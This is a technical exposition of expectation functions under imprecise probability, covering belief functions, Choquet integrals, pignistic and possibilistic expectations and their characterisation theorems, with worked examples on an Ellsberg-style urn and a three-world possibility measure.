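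The inequality for two gambles does not imply the one for three. The set of three measures in the previous section gives every single world lower probability 0 and every pair of worlds lower probability 3/8. The resulting capacity is 2-monotone, so its Choquet integral satisfies the two-gamble inequality. The three-gamble inequality fails for bets on the three pairs. At least one of these bets always wins, any two win together in only one world, which has lower probability 0, and all three never win together. The inequality would therefore require 1 ≥ 3 × 3/8 = 9/8. Equivalently, a mass function would have to assign 3/8 to each pair, but masses cannot total more than 1.

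### Halpern and Pucella's theorem

A function E on gambles is the expected belief of some belief function if and only if it has four properties:

- E is monotone.
- E(aX + b) = aE(X) + b for every a ≥ 0 and every constant b.
- E(X + Z) = E(X) + E(Z) whenever X and Z are comonotonic.
- E satisfies the inclusion-exclusion inequality for every number of gambles.

The belief function is unique.

Expected belief has the first three properties because it is a Choquet integral, and the argument with masses above proves the fourth.

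Conversely, if E has the four properties, then by Schmeidler's theorem the first three make E the Choquet integral of exactly one capacity, whose value on each event A is E(1_A). In that proof, monotonicity makes the set function a capacity, and comonotonic additivity splits each gamble into its layers. The only new step is applying the inclusion-exclusion inequality to indicators, which makes the capacity a belief function. As in Schmeidler's theorem, the second property is stronger than necessary, and Halpern and Pucella remark that E(b) = b for constants is enough.

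In their 2002 conference paper, Halpern and Pucella had a different third property. If U₁ ⊇ U₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Uₙ are nested events and a₁, …, aₙ are non-negative, then

E(a₁1_{U₁} + … + aₙ1_{Uₙ}) = a₁E(1_{U₁}) + … + aₙE(1_{Uₙ}).

They did not know then whether this condition generalised to arbitrary gambles. Comonotonic additivity, which they used in 2007, is that generalisation. The older condition is enough to split a gamble into its layers, even though it looks weaker, and once E is a Choquet integral, E is additive for all comonotonic gambles.

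### Why superadditivity follows

The list does not include superadditivity, although every expected belief is superadditive. This follows from writing expected belief in terms of masses, because the worst payoff of X + Y in an event U is at least the sum of the worst payoffs of X and Y in U, with equality if one world in U is worst for both.

Another argument, called *uncrossing*, uses only 2-monotonicity. *Choquet extension of non-monotone submodular setfunctions* (2025) uses it to prove the mirror-image result for subadditivity. We write X and Y as sums of their layers. These layers sum to X + Y, but their events need not be nested. Whenever two events A and B are not nested, we replace them with A ∪ B and A ∩ B. The sum of the indicators stays the same, and by 2-monotonicity the sum of the capacities does not fall. After finitely many replacements all the events are nested, so they are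 the layers of X + Y.

In the urn, X consists of layers of height 3 on {red, black} and {black}, and Y of layers of height 3 on {red, yellow} and {yellow}. Their combined value is 3 × (1/3 + 0 + 1/3 + 0) = 2. Uncrossing {red, black} and {red, yellow} gives W and {red}, and raises the value to 4. Uncrossing {black} and {yellow} gives {black, yellow} and the empty event, and raises the value to 6. Finally, uncrossing {red} and {black, yellow} gives a second copy of W and the empty event, and leaves the value unchanged. The two layers of height 3 on W form the constant gamble 6.

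The uncrossing argument is one of several proofs. The earliest proof König knows of is Topsøe's from 1974 (*The (Sub/Super)Additivity Assertion of Choquet*, 2003), and Alfonsi gives another elementary one (*A simple proof for the convexity of the Choquet integral*, 2015).

### Comonotonic additivity is redundant

The theorem assumes the inclusion-exclusion inequality for all gambles, but the proof uses it only for indicators, so the assumptions are stronger than necessary. We can weaken them either by requiring the inequality only for indicators or by keeping it for all gambles and dropping comonotonic additivity.

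Suppose for the moment that E is a coherent lower prevision, and apply the two-gamble inequality to X and a constant c. The larger of X and c is c plus the excess of X over c, so its value is c + E(excess). The inequality becomes

E(min(X, c)) + E(excess of X over c) ≥ E(X).

Superadditivity gives the opposite inequality, because the two gambles on the left add up to X. E is therefore additive whenever we cut a gamble at a fixed level. Couceiro and Marichal proved that this property is equivalent to comonotonic additivity. De Cooman and colleagues proved that a coherent lower prevision on all gambles satisfies the two-gamble inequality if and only if it is comonotonically additive.

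This argument assumes superadditivity, which is not on Halpern and Pucella's list. An idea at the end of Choquet's *Theory of capacities* fills the gap. He asserted that any function that scales with positive factors and satisfies the two-gamble inequality is superadditive, but he proved this only for smooth functions of finitely many non-negative payoffs x₁, …, xₙ. Let Dₖₗ be the second derivative of E with respect to xₖ and xₗ.

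1. If E scales, then multiplying all payoffs by the same factor leaves its first derivatives unchanged. Hence x₁Dₖ₁ + … + xₙDₖₙ = 0 for every k.
2. The two-gamble inequality implies Dₖₗ ≥ 0 for k ≠ l. An increase in one payoff is worth at least as much when another payoff is higher.
3. For any direction z, step 1 gives Σ zₖzₗDₖₗ = −½ Σ xₖxₗ(zₖ/xₖ − zₗ/xₗ)²Dₖₗ, with both sums over all k and l. The terms with k = l vanish on the right, and by step 2 the rest cannot make the right-hand side positive.

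So E is concave. It is also superadditive, because E(X + Y) = 2E((X + Y)/2) by scaling, and this is at least E(X) + E(Y) by concavity.

Expected belief is not smooth, since the worst world in an event can change abruptly as payoffs change. König proved, without assuming smoothness, that any monotone function of non-negative payoffs that scales and satisfies the two-gamble inequality is superadditive. He also showed that Choquet's original assertion, which also allowed other orderings of the gambles, is false in general. Suppose we order points in the plane by their first coordinate and use the second only to break ties. Then one of any two points is their maximum and the other is their minimum, so the two-gamble inequality holds trivially for every function, including ones that are not superadditive.

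König's theorem extends to gambles with negative payoffs if E also satisfies E(X + c) = E(X) + c for every gamble X and constant c. The proof adds a constant large enough to make the payoffs non-negative, applies the theorem and then subtracts the constant. This extension and the result of De Cooman and colleagues together imply that comonotonic additivity is redundant in Halpern and Pucella's theorem, because monotonicity, positive affine homogeneity and the inclusion-exclusion inequality for gambles already characterise expected belief.

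The shorter list needs its other properties at full strength. Correct values for constants, for example, can no longer replace positive affine homogeneity. On two worlds with payoffs x and y, let

E(x, y) = min(x, 1) + max(y − 1, 0).

This function is monotone and gives every constant its own value. It satisfies the inclusion-exclusion inequality with equality, because it is a sum of non-decreasing functions of single payoffs. But (1, 0) and (2, 0) both have the value 1, so E does not scale and is not an expected belief. If a function respects added constants but does not scale, the two-gamble inequality does not guarantee superadditivity. Marinacci and Montrucchio (2008) show in *On concavity and supermodularity* that it still implies concavity, the property of the expectation functions behind convex risk measures.

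Nor is the inequality for indicators enough on the shorter list. De Cooman and colleagues consider the lower expectation

E(x, y, z) = min{y, z, (x + z)/2}

on three worlds. On events it agrees with the belief function that has mass 1/2 on the last two worlds and 1/2 on W. But it gives the gamble (0, 1, 2) the value 1, whereas the expected belief is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. The two-gamble inequality fails for this gamble and the constant 1, since their maximum and minimum have values 1 and 1/2, which add up to less than 1 + 1. De Cooman and colleagues prove that the values of a belief function on events have exactly one coherent extension to gambles that satisfies the two-gamble inequality, and this is expected belief.

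### Smets's alternative: dividing the mass evenly

Expected belief treats the mass m(U) on an event U as if it all went to the world in U where the gamble pays least. Philippe Smets, who developed a theory of belief functions called the *transferable belief model*, proposed dividing the mass evenly instead, so that each world in U receives m(U) divided by the number of worlds in U. The result is a probability measure, which he called *pignistic*, from the Latin word for a wager. The pignistic expectation of a gamble is its ordinary expectation under this measure.

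In the urn, black and yellow receive 1/3 each, so X has pignistic expectation 3. So does Y, and the two values add up to 6, the value of the pair. The price of this linearity is that different belief functions can have the same expectation. Three mass functions on the urn's colours all lead to the pignistic measure (1/3, 1/3, 1/3):

| Mass function | Expected belief of X | Pignistic expectation of X |
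|---|---|---|
| 1/3 on each single colour | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 on {red}, 2/3 on {black, yellow} | 1 | 3 |
| 1 on {red, black, yellow} | 0 | 3 |

Pignistic expectations therefore satisfy the characterisation of probability measures, and the belief function cannot be recovered from them. Smets accepted this loss of information because he separated believing from betting. On his view, a person stores and updates evidence as masses and converts them into probabilities only when they must make a decision. At that point de Finetti's argument for a single price applies, and someone who prices bets this way at a single moment cannot suffer a sure loss.

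The even division follows from two further assumptions. First, if a coin toss decides which of two belief functions applies, the betting probabilities should mix in the same proportion as the belief functions. Second, when all the mass is on one event U, the worlds in U should receive equal probabilities and the other worlds none. Since every belief function is a mixture of belief functions that each put all their mass on a single event, these assumptions determine the pignistic measure. Shapley used the same division to share out a coalition's gains.

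The second assumption makes prices depend on how finely we describe the worlds. Suppose some yellow balls are glossy and others matt, again in unknown proportion. The pignistic expectation now divides the mass of 2/3 equally among three worlds instead of two, so black receives 2/9 instead of 1/3. The pignistic expectation of X falls from 3 to 7/3, although neither X nor the evidence for black has changed. Expected belief stays at 1, because splitting a world does not affect the worst payoff.

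Updating causes another difficulty. In Dempster's rule of conditioning, each mass moves to the part of its event that the new information leaves open. On learning that the ball is not yellow, a person moves the mass of 2/3 from {black, yellow} to {black}, so the price of a bet on black becomes 2/3. Conditioning the pignistic measure (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) would have given 1/2. An opponent who knows that the person will learn whether the ball is yellow can exploit the difference:

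- Before the announcement, the person sells a one-unit bet on black for 1/2, with the sale cancelled if the ball is yellow.
- The person also buys, for 1/6, a ticket that pays 1/4 if the ball is not yellow.
- If the announcement is "not yellow", the person buys a one-unit bet on black for 2/3.

Every trade is fair by the person's probabilities at the time. If the ball is yellow, the person loses the 1/6 paid for the ticket. Otherwise, the two bets on black cancel, leaving a loss of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and the person gains 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 on the ticket, so the net loss is 1/12. A defender could say that the person should anticipate the announcement and ask 2/3 for the cancellable bet from the start, but that price contradicts the probabilities of 1/3 that the person uses for all the other bets.

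### Preferences that lead to the worst case

The economist Jean-Yves Jaffray gave a preference argument for weighting by mass in *Linear utility theory for belief functions* (1989). A gamble turns a belief function on worlds into one on payoffs by moving the mass of each event to the set of payoffs the gamble can give in that event. For example, the gamble X moves mass 1/3 to {3} and 2/3 to {0, 6}. Any mixture of two belief functions is a belief function, so the axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive expected utility for lotteries also apply to belief functions. The central axiom is again independence, now for mixtures of belief functions. A person who satisfies the axioms ranks options by Σ m(B)u(B), where m(B) is the mass on the set of payoffs B and u(B) is the utility of knowing only that the payoff lies in B.

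The utility of a set can reflect pessimism or optimism, most simply as α times the worst payoff plus 1 − α times the best. In the urn, X then has the value α + 5(1 − α), which is expected belief if α = 1 and the upper expectation if α = 0. The axioms support weighting by mass, but complete pessimism (α = 1) is an additional assumption. If we drop the axiom that a person can compare any two options, a similar theory gives each option an interval of utilities and leaves some pairs unranked.

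Smets's expectation is also a mass-weighted sum, but it uses the average payoff instead of the worst, so independence alone does not rule it out. Smets and Jaffray disagree about whether the number of worlds matters. Suppose all the mass is on a set of three worlds. The gambles (0, 0, 6) and (0, 6, 6) both transfer that mass to the payoff set {0, 6}, so Jaffray's theory must value them equally, but their pignistic expectations are 2 and 4. Someone who thinks that ignorance gives no reason to count worlds will side with Jaffray. But the second gamble never pays less than the first and sometimes pays more, so indifference is hard to accept if the middle world is a serious possibility. Expected belief also values the gambles equally, since both have worst payoff 0.

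Jaffray and Wakker report that Jaffray justified the independence condition in 1992 by interpreting belief functions as lower probabilities. The interpretation works because the core of a mixture of two belief functions consists exactly of the mixtures of a measure from one core with a measure from the other. We can therefore picture a mixture as a coin toss that decides which of two uncertain situations the person faces, and a common third option does not affect the choice.

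This independence condition is compatible with a preference for hedging. Tossing a coin to choose between X and Y gives a mixture worth 1, because the masses map to the same sets of payoffs under both gambles. Holding half of each guarantees 3, because the two halves offset each other in every world.

### Bets that evidence settles

Walley's coherence conditions permit someone to use expected belief as a buying price, but they also permit lower expectations that come from no belief function. A betting argument that singles out belief functions therefore needs a different kind of bet. Jaffray described one in another 1989 paper, under the name *partially resolving uncertainty*. The parties to the bet learn that the actual world lies in some event U, but they may never learn which world it is. The seller pays the amount that this evidence guarantees, which is min_U X.

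For such bets we can restore de Finetti's rule that a person names one price P(X) and accepts trades on either side of it. The gain from c units is c(min_U X − P(X)), which depends on U rather than on the actual world. Let every non-empty event be a possible outcome of the investigation. De Finetti's theorem, applied to these events in place of worlds, says that the person avoids a sure loss exactly when some probability measure m on the events satisfies

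P(X) = Σ m(U)·min_U X for every gamble X.

This m is a mass function, so the prices are expected beliefs. The prices need not be additive, because the settlements are not. For example, if the parties to a bet on the urn learn only that the ball is not red, separate contracts for X and Y each pay 0, while a single contract for X + Y pays 6.

The argument suits cases where the evidence will remain incomplete. Jaffray and Wakker give imprecise samples and incomplete databases as examples of information that suits belief functions, and a contract that pays only what the records prove would fit the argument. The argument does not apply to Ellsberg's urn if someone looks at the ball and pays according to its colour. For such bets, avoiding a sure loss gives no reason to prefer a belief function to any other coherent lower prevision.

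## Possibility measures: the maximum rule on events

A belief function can put mass on any collection of events, but if those events are nested, so that one of any two contains the other, then the dual plausibility function is a possibility measure. The plausibility of an event A is the total mass of the events that overlap A, meaning they share at least one world with it. If a nested event overlaps A, so does every larger one. Since this holds for any event B as well, either every nested event that overlaps A also overlaps B, or the reverse. The larger of these two collections contains exactly the nested events that overlap A ∪ B, so the plausibility of A ∪ B is the larger of the two plausibilities.

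Every possibility measure arises in this way. List the worlds from most to least possible, with possibilities π₁ = 1 ≥ π₂ ≥ … ≥ πₙ, and give the event that contains the first i worlds the mass πᵢ − πᵢ₊₁, where πₙ₊₁ = 0. The masses sum to π₁ = 1. If the most possible world in A is the k-th, then the events that meet A are those with at least k worlds, and their masses add up to πₖ = Poss(A).

Suppose worlds 1, 2 and 3 have possibilities 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The masses are then 0.4 on {1}, 0.4 on {1, 2} and 0.2 on {1, 2, 3}. *Representation of maxitive measures* (Poncet, 2014) describes an equivalent random procedure, which draws a level between 0 and 1 and keeps every world whose possibility is at least that level. A level above 0.6 leaves only world 1, which accounts for the mass of 0.4 on {1}.

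Because the masses are nested, some world has possibility 1. For every event, either the event or its complement contains that world and so has possibility 1. A possibility measure therefore cannot give 1/2 to both sides of a fair coin. The only probability measures that are also possibility measures put all their weight on one world.

### Upper and lower expectation

Halpern and Pucella define the expectation of a gamble under a possibility measure as its Choquet integral, as Dubois and Prade had done in 1987. For the gamble X = (3, 6, 0) and the possibilities above, the layer formula gives

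E(X) = 0 + 3·Poss({1, 2}) + 3·Poss({2}) = 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.8.

Calculating the expectation from the masses gives the same value. The expectation for a belief function weights the worst payoff in each event by the event's mass, and the expectation for the dual plausibility function weights the best payoff. Here the best payoffs are 3, 6 and 6, so the expectation is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.8.

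This is the upper expectation over all probability measures μ with μ(A) ≤ Poss(A) for every event A. Moving each mass to the world in its event where X is largest produces the measure (0.4, 0.6, 0), under which X has expectation 4.8. Membership of the set is easy to check because only the nested events matter. Martin, Prim and Williams (2021) recall in *Decision-making with possibilistic inferential models* that μ belongs to the set if and only if, for every level α, it gives the worlds with possibility above α a total probability of at least 1 − α. In the example, world 1 must have probability at least 0.4, and worlds 1 and 2 together must have at least 0.8. These conditions are enough because an event with possibility α contains only worlds with possibility α or less, and those worlds together have probability at most α.

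Like every upper expectation, E is subadditive. The gamble Y = (3, 0, 6) has the value 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.6. The values of X and Y add up to 4.8 + 3.6 = 8.4, but X + Y pays 6 in every world, so its value is 6.

The dual of a possibility measure is its *necessity measure*, Nec(A) = 1 − Poss(not A), which is the belief function with the same nested masses. Since "not both A and B" is the union of "not A" and "not B", the maximum rule for possibility gives a minimum rule for necessity, Nec(A ∩ B) = min(Nec(A), Nec(B)). *Conditional Aggregation-Based Choquet Integral as a Choquet Integral on a Hyperspace* (2023) calls possibility measures *maxitive* and necessity measures *minitive*.

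The Choquet integral for the necessity measure is the lower expectation. For X, it is

0 + 3·Nec({1, 2}) + 3·Nec({2}) = 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.4.

Weighting the worst payoffs in the three nested events, 3, 3 and 0, also gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, which equals −E(−X). Someone who uses the two expectations as prices buys X for at most 2.4 and sells it for at least 4.8.

### The characterisation

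Halpern and Pucella prove that a function E on gambles is the expectation function of a possibility measure if and only if it is monotone, positively affinely homogeneous and comonotonically additive, and obeys the maximum rule on indicators:

E(1_{A∪B}) = max(E(1_A), E(1_B)) for all events A and B.

The possibility measure is unique.

Every Choquet integral has the first three properties. Since E(1_A) = Poss(A), the fourth is the maximum rule for events.

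Conversely, by Schmeidler's theorem, the first three properties imply that E is the Choquet integral with respect to exactly one capacity, which assigns E(1_A) to each event A. The fourth property is the maximum rule for this capacity, so the capacity is a possibility measure.

The list needs neither subadditivity nor the reversed inclusion-exclusion inequality that plausibility functions satisfy. Both follow from the nested masses.

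Monotonicity is redundant here. The proof of Schmeidler's theorem uses it to show that the set function never decreases as an event grows, but the maximum rule already implies this. The proof also uses it to extend scaling to all real factors, which positive affine homogeneity already covers. Alternatively, we can keep monotonicity and weaken positive affine homogeneity to E(1) = 1.

Comonotonic additivity is essential, even if E is an upper expectation. Among the three measures (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.2), the greatest probability of each event is exactly its possibility in the example, so their upper expectation satisfies the maximum rule on indicators. But it gives the gamble (0, 1, 2) the value 0.6, whereas the possibilistic expectation is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The measure (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is also compatible with the possibilities, gives the gamble this higher value.

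### Why the rule stops at indicators

The inclusion-exclusion inequality for belief functions extends from events to all gambles, but the maximum rule does not. With the same possibilities, the constant 0.5 has the value 0.5 and the indicator of world 2 has the value 0.6. Their pointwise maximum, (0.5, 1, 0.5), has the value 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, whereas the maximum rule would give 0.6.

The gap arises because the maximum has the better of the two payoffs for all of the mass, while each gamble alone has it for only part. The better payoff is the constant's 0.5 for the mass of 0.4 on {1}, and the indicator's 1 for the remaining mass of 0.6. The maximum therefore gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8.

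Requiring the rule for all gambles would leave very few expectation functions. Suppose E has positive affine homogeneity and preserves all maxima, and let p = E(1_A). The maximum of the constant p and 1_A is p + (1 − p)·1_A, so its value is p + (1 − p)p. The rule requires this to equal p, so p must be 0 or 1. Any gamble X is the maximum, over all worlds w, of the gambles

min X + (X(w) − min X)·1_w.

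Hence E(X) is the highest payoff of X among the worlds whose indicators have the value 1. Such a function can distinguish possible worlds from impossible ones, but it cannot represent intermediate degrees of possibility.

### Integrals that preserve maxima

Two other integrals keep the maximum rule for all gambles with non-negative payoffs and give up part of affine homogeneity instead. The *Shilkret integral* multiplies each payoff by the possibility of its world and takes the largest product:

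max over w of X(w)·Poss(w).

The *Sugeno integral* requires payoffs on the same scale as possibilities, here from 0 to 1. It replaces the product with the smaller of the two numbers:

max over w of min(X(w), Poss(w)).

Poncet treats both as special cases of one integral. This integral uses a maximum where ordinary integration uses a sum, and it does not fix how to combine payoffs with possibilities.

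All three integrals give an indicator the possibility of its event, but they differ on other gambles:

| Gamble | Choquet | Shilkret | Sugeno |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 1, 0.5), the maximum of these two | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, 0.5, 0), half of (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Halving (0, 1, 0) should halve its value to 0.3, but the Sugeno integral gives 0.5, so it fails scaling. The Shilkret integral scales correctly but fails when we add a constant. Adding 0.5 to (0, 0.5, 0) produces (0.5, 1, 0.5), whose value should be 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 but is 0.6. The Sugeno integral also fails this test, giving 0.6 instead of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

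Both integrals can be characterised by writing a gamble as a maximum of simpler gambles. A non-negative gamble X is the maximum of the gambles X(w)·1_w. A function E that preserves maxima and multiplication by non-negative constants must therefore give X the largest value of X(w)·E(1_w), which is the Shilkret integral. If the payoffs of X lie between 0 and 1, X is also the maximum of the gambles min(X(w), 1_w). A function that preserves maxima, and minima between a gamble and a constant, then gives the Sugeno integral.

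It is also possible to keep maxima and added constants and give up scaling. Kupper and Zapata (2021), in *Weakly maxitive set functions and their possibility distributions*, use an integral of this kind, due to Cattaneo, that also allows negative payoffs. With a possibility measure it becomes

max over w of [X(w) + log Poss(w)].

This is the upper-expectation version of the convex risk measures discussed earlier, with a penalty for each world instead of each probability measure. Our gamble (3, 6, 0) has value 6 + log 0.6 ≈ 5.49. Adding 1 to every payoff adds 1 to this value, but doubling the payoffs gives about 11.49 instead of 10.98. A unit bet on world 2 is worth about 0.49, so the value of an indicator is no longer the possibility of its event.

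### Numerical and ordinal degrees

If a possibility of 0.6 means that the probability is at most 0.6, the Choquet integral is the natural choice, because it is the highest expectation compatible with all such bounds. Kupper and Zapata point out that the Shilkret integral is not a coherent prevision unless all possibilities are 0 or 1. For example, someone who uses it to set selling prices will sell (0.5, 1, 0.5) for 0.6. This amounts to paying out 0.5 for certain and selling (0, 0.5, 0) for the remaining 0.1, although they ask 0.3 for (0, 0.5, 0) alone. These prices are incoherent, but they do not lead to a sure loss, because no gamble pays more than its price in the world with possibility 1.

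The Sugeno integral suits degrees that only express an order, such as "quite possible" and "barely possible", because it uses only comparisons. The Choquet integral uses differences and products, which have no meaning for such degrees, so its result depends on the numbers we choose for them. With possibilities 1, 0.6 and 0.2, it gives the gamble (0.5, 1, 0) the value 0.8, above a sure payoff of 0.75. Squaring all possibilities and payoffs changes no comparison between them, but it reverses the Choquet ranking, with the gamble now worth 0.52 and the sure payoff 0.5625. The Sugeno integral favours the sure payoff both times, by 0.75 to 0.6 and then by 0.5625 to 0.36.

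To use the Sugeno integral, however, a person must be able to judge whether a payoff is "higher" than a degree of possibility. The Sugeno and Shilkret integrals are also unchanged by many improvements to a gamble. For example, the Sugeno integral gives (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0.5) the same value, although the second gamble pays more in the most possible world and never pays less.

In many applications the possibilities are rough but the payoffs are amounts of money. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) recommends the Choquet integral when utilities are numerical and a gain in one outcome can compensate for a loss in another. A cautious person uses the integral with the necessity measure, which gives X = (3, 6, 0) a value of 2.4, and an adventurous person uses it with the possibility measure, which gives 4.8. The integral still treats possibilities as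 numbers, so it does not answer the objection about ordinal degrees.

### Possibility measures in statistics

Statisticians have recently used possibility measures to express what data show about an unknown parameter when there is no prior information. Here the worlds are the possible values of the parameter. In the approach that Martin (2025) reviews in *Possibilistic inferential models*, the possibility of a value θ is the probability of getting data that fit θ no better than the observed data do, assuming θ is the true value. Fit is the likelihood of θ divided by the highest likelihood of any value. This possibility is a p-value for θ, and it equals 1 for the best-fitting value.

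If θ is the true value, its possibility is α or less with probability at most α. The values with possibility above α therefore form a confidence set, which contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α in repeated sampling. By the test above, the associated set of probability measures consists of those that give each of these confidence sets probability at least 1 − α.

The Choquet expectation of a loss then averages the worst loss in each confidence set over all levels from 0 to 1. It equals the upper expected loss over the set of measures, but calculating it doesn't require searching through them. Martin and colleagues choose the action that minimises this expectation. They reject the lower expected loss as a criterion because minimising it amounts to treating the best-fitting value as the truth.

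For instance, suppose a single observation x comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, and the loss for an estimate a is its squared error. If d is the distance between a and x, the upper expected loss is about d² + 1.6d + 1, while a Bayesian with a flat prior has expected loss d² + 1. Both are smallest at a = x, but for an estimate one unit away, the upper expected loss is about 3.6 and the Bayesian expected loss is 2.

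Martin and colleagues argue that the Bayesian figure can be overconfident. They simulated 5,000 samples of 15 trials with a success rate of 0.6, and calculated the net gain of someone who accepts a squared-error loss in return for a payment equal to its expected value. On average, a Bayesian with a uniform prior lost 0.0025, while someone who was paid the upper expected loss instead gained 0.0069.

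A higher price brings in more money, so the second figure alone is not evidence of better judgement. The Bayesian's loss also depends on the chosen success rate. If success rates came from the uniform prior, the average net gain would be 0, with losses at some rates offsetting gains at others. So the simulation is evidence against the Bayesian price only when nothing justifies the prior, which is the case Martin and colleagues consider.

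A possibility measure that gives every value possibility 1 is never misleading but is uninformative, so statisticians also need a way to compare informativeness. Raner (2026) does this in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* with the Choquet integral and a penalty for the size of the confidence sets. In the simplest version, the integral is the average size of the sets over all levels, which equals the area under the curve of possibilities. In the three-world example, the nested events contain one, two and three worlds and have an average size of 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8, which is also the sum of the possibilities, 1 + 0.6 + 0.2.

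Raner shows that, for a normal mean with known variance, the usual confidence intervals have the smallest average length among those that shift with the data. Other penalties can rank procedures differently. For example, a procedure that is efficient for squared error in a parameter may not be efficient for squared error in its logarithm.

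## Testing which representation an expectation function comes from

Given a formula for E on finitely many worlds, we can use the characterisation theorems to find which representations, if any, yield E. We check whether E has all the properties on each list.

### The procedure

1. Check that E(b) = b for every constant b and that raising payoffs never lowers E. A function that fails either check comes from none of the representations.
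2. Calculate v(A) = E(1_A) for every event A. Apart from ∅ and W, there are six events on three worlds and 2ⁿ − 2 on n worlds. If a probability measure, capacity, belief function or possibility measure yields E, it must be v.
3. Compare E with the Choquet integral of v. For gambles that rank the worlds in one particular order, the integral is a fixed weighted sum of the payoffs, so on three worlds we compare six formulas, one for each order. If E and the integral always agree, E comes from the capacity v, and the remaining steps need only the values of v. If they differ on even one gamble, no capacity yields E, and only sets of probability measures remain.
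4. Test superadditivity. If E is a Choquet integral, check whether v is 2-monotone. Otherwise, check that E(aX) = aE(X) for a > 0 and that E(X + Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) for all gambles. A minimum of several expectations always passes. E is a lower expectation exactly when it passes this step.
5. If E is a Choquet integral, calculate the weights that a mass function for v would need. The capacity v is a belief function exactly when none of them is negative.
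6. If E is a Choquet integral, compare v(A) with the values of the single worlds in A. E comes from a probability measure if v(A) is always their sum, and from a possibility measure if v(A) is always the largest of them.

Steps 4 and 5 test for lower expectations and belief functions. To test for upper expectations and plausibility functions, we apply the procedure to −E(−X) instead.

The weights in step 5 are the *Möbius inverse* of v. We calculate them from the smallest events upwards: m(A) is v(A) minus the total weight of all smaller events inside A. The closed formula is

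m(A) = Σ (−1)^|A∖B| v(B),

where B runs over all events contained in A, and |A∖B| is the number of worlds in A but not in B. On three worlds, W has the weight 1, minus the values of the three pairs, plus the values of the three single worlds.

Step 3 becomes a finite calculation if we already know that E is a lower expectation. Take a gamble X whose payoffs all differ. Applying superadditivity to its layers gives E(X) ≥ E_v(X). Suppose the two are equal, and let μ be a measure in M(E) that minimises the expectation of X. Each layer's event has a probability under μ at least as large as its value under v, so equality means that μ matches v on all of them. Then E(Y) ≤ E_μ(Y) = E_v(Y) for every gamble Y that ranks the worlds as X does. Superadditivity also gives E(Y) ≥ E_v(Y), so E agrees with the Choquet integral on all these gambles. On three worlds, we therefore only need to test the six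 rearrangements of (1, 2, 3).

The number of events limits the procedure, because n worlds have 2ⁿ events, which is about a million for twenty worlds and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Vu, Destercke and Pichon (2026), in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities*, treat a full list of values as intractable, and their general algorithms obtain v(A) for one event at a time. Possibility measures are easier, because at most n weights of the dual necessity measure differ from 0. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, use this to calculate several measures of uncertainty in time proportional to n, after sorting the worlds by possibility.

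### Properties and overlaps

All the expectation functions in this table are monotone and assign each constant its own value. "Linear" means that E comes from a single probability measure, and a world is certain if it has probability 1.

| Source of E | Choquet integral | Superadditive | Subadditive | Möbius weights | Maximum rule on events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability measure | always | always | always | non-negative, and 0 except on single worlds | only if one world is certain |
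| Set of measures (lower expectation) | sometimes | always | only if linear | sometimes negative | only if one world is certain |
| Set of measures (upper expectation) | sometimes | only if linear | always | some negative unless linear | sometimes |
| Capacity | always | if 2-monotone | if the dual is 2-monotone | sometimes negative | sometimes |
| Belief function | always | always | only if linear | non-negative | only if one world is certain |
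| Possibility measure | always | only if one world is certain | always | some negative unless one world is certain | always |

Every probability measure is a belief function, and every belief function is a 2-monotone capacity. The Choquet integrals of 2-monotone capacities are exactly the functions that are both Choquet integrals and lower expectations. Neither class contains the other, since the midrange is a Choquet integral but not a lower expectation, and the reverse holds for the example of De Cooman and colleagues below. The only measures that are both possibility measures and belief functions are those that make one world certain.

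Walley (1999) places possibility measures at the bottom of a single scale of generality, below belief functions, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*. He can do this because he treats a possibility measure and its dual necessity measure as one model, and the necessity measure is a belief function. He also reports that, in his experience, most lower probabilities in applications are not 2-monotone.

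### Negative weights

We can still calculate with negative weights, although they cannot be amounts of evidence. Miranda, Grabisch and Gil (2007), in *Axiomatic structure of k-additive capacities*, recall that the formula Σ m(A)·min_A X gives the Choquet integral for every capacity, whatever the signs of the weights. For the median of three payoffs, each pair of worlds has weight 1 and W has weight −2. If the payoffs are (1, 2, 3), the lowest payoffs in the three pairs are 1, 1 and 2, and the lowest in W is 1, so the formula gives 1 + 1 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, the median.

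A capacity on three worlds gives W a weight of at least −2, because each pair has a value of at most 1 and each single world has a value of at least 0. *Exact bounds of the Möbius inverse of monotone set functions* (Grabisch and Miranda, 2015) gives the exact bounds for any number of worlds.

The weights also show which conditions v satisfies. For a world i in an event A, the weights of all events inside A that contain i add up to the amount by which v grows when i joins the rest of A. If we count only the events that contain both i and j, the sum is the extra growth from adding i when j is already present. This gives three conditions of increasing strength:

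- v never decreases as an event grows if all sums for one world are non-negative.
- v is also 2-monotone if all sums for two worlds are non-negative.
- v is a belief function if every single weight is non-negative.

For the median, world 1 belongs to two pairs and to W, so its sum over all of W is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which monotonicity allows. Worlds 1 and 2 together belong to only one pair and to W, so their sum is 1 − 2 = −1, and the median's capacity is therefore not 2-monotone.

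### The error of testing on events alone

Step 3 is necessary even if the values of E on events form a belief function, because E may still not be expected belief.

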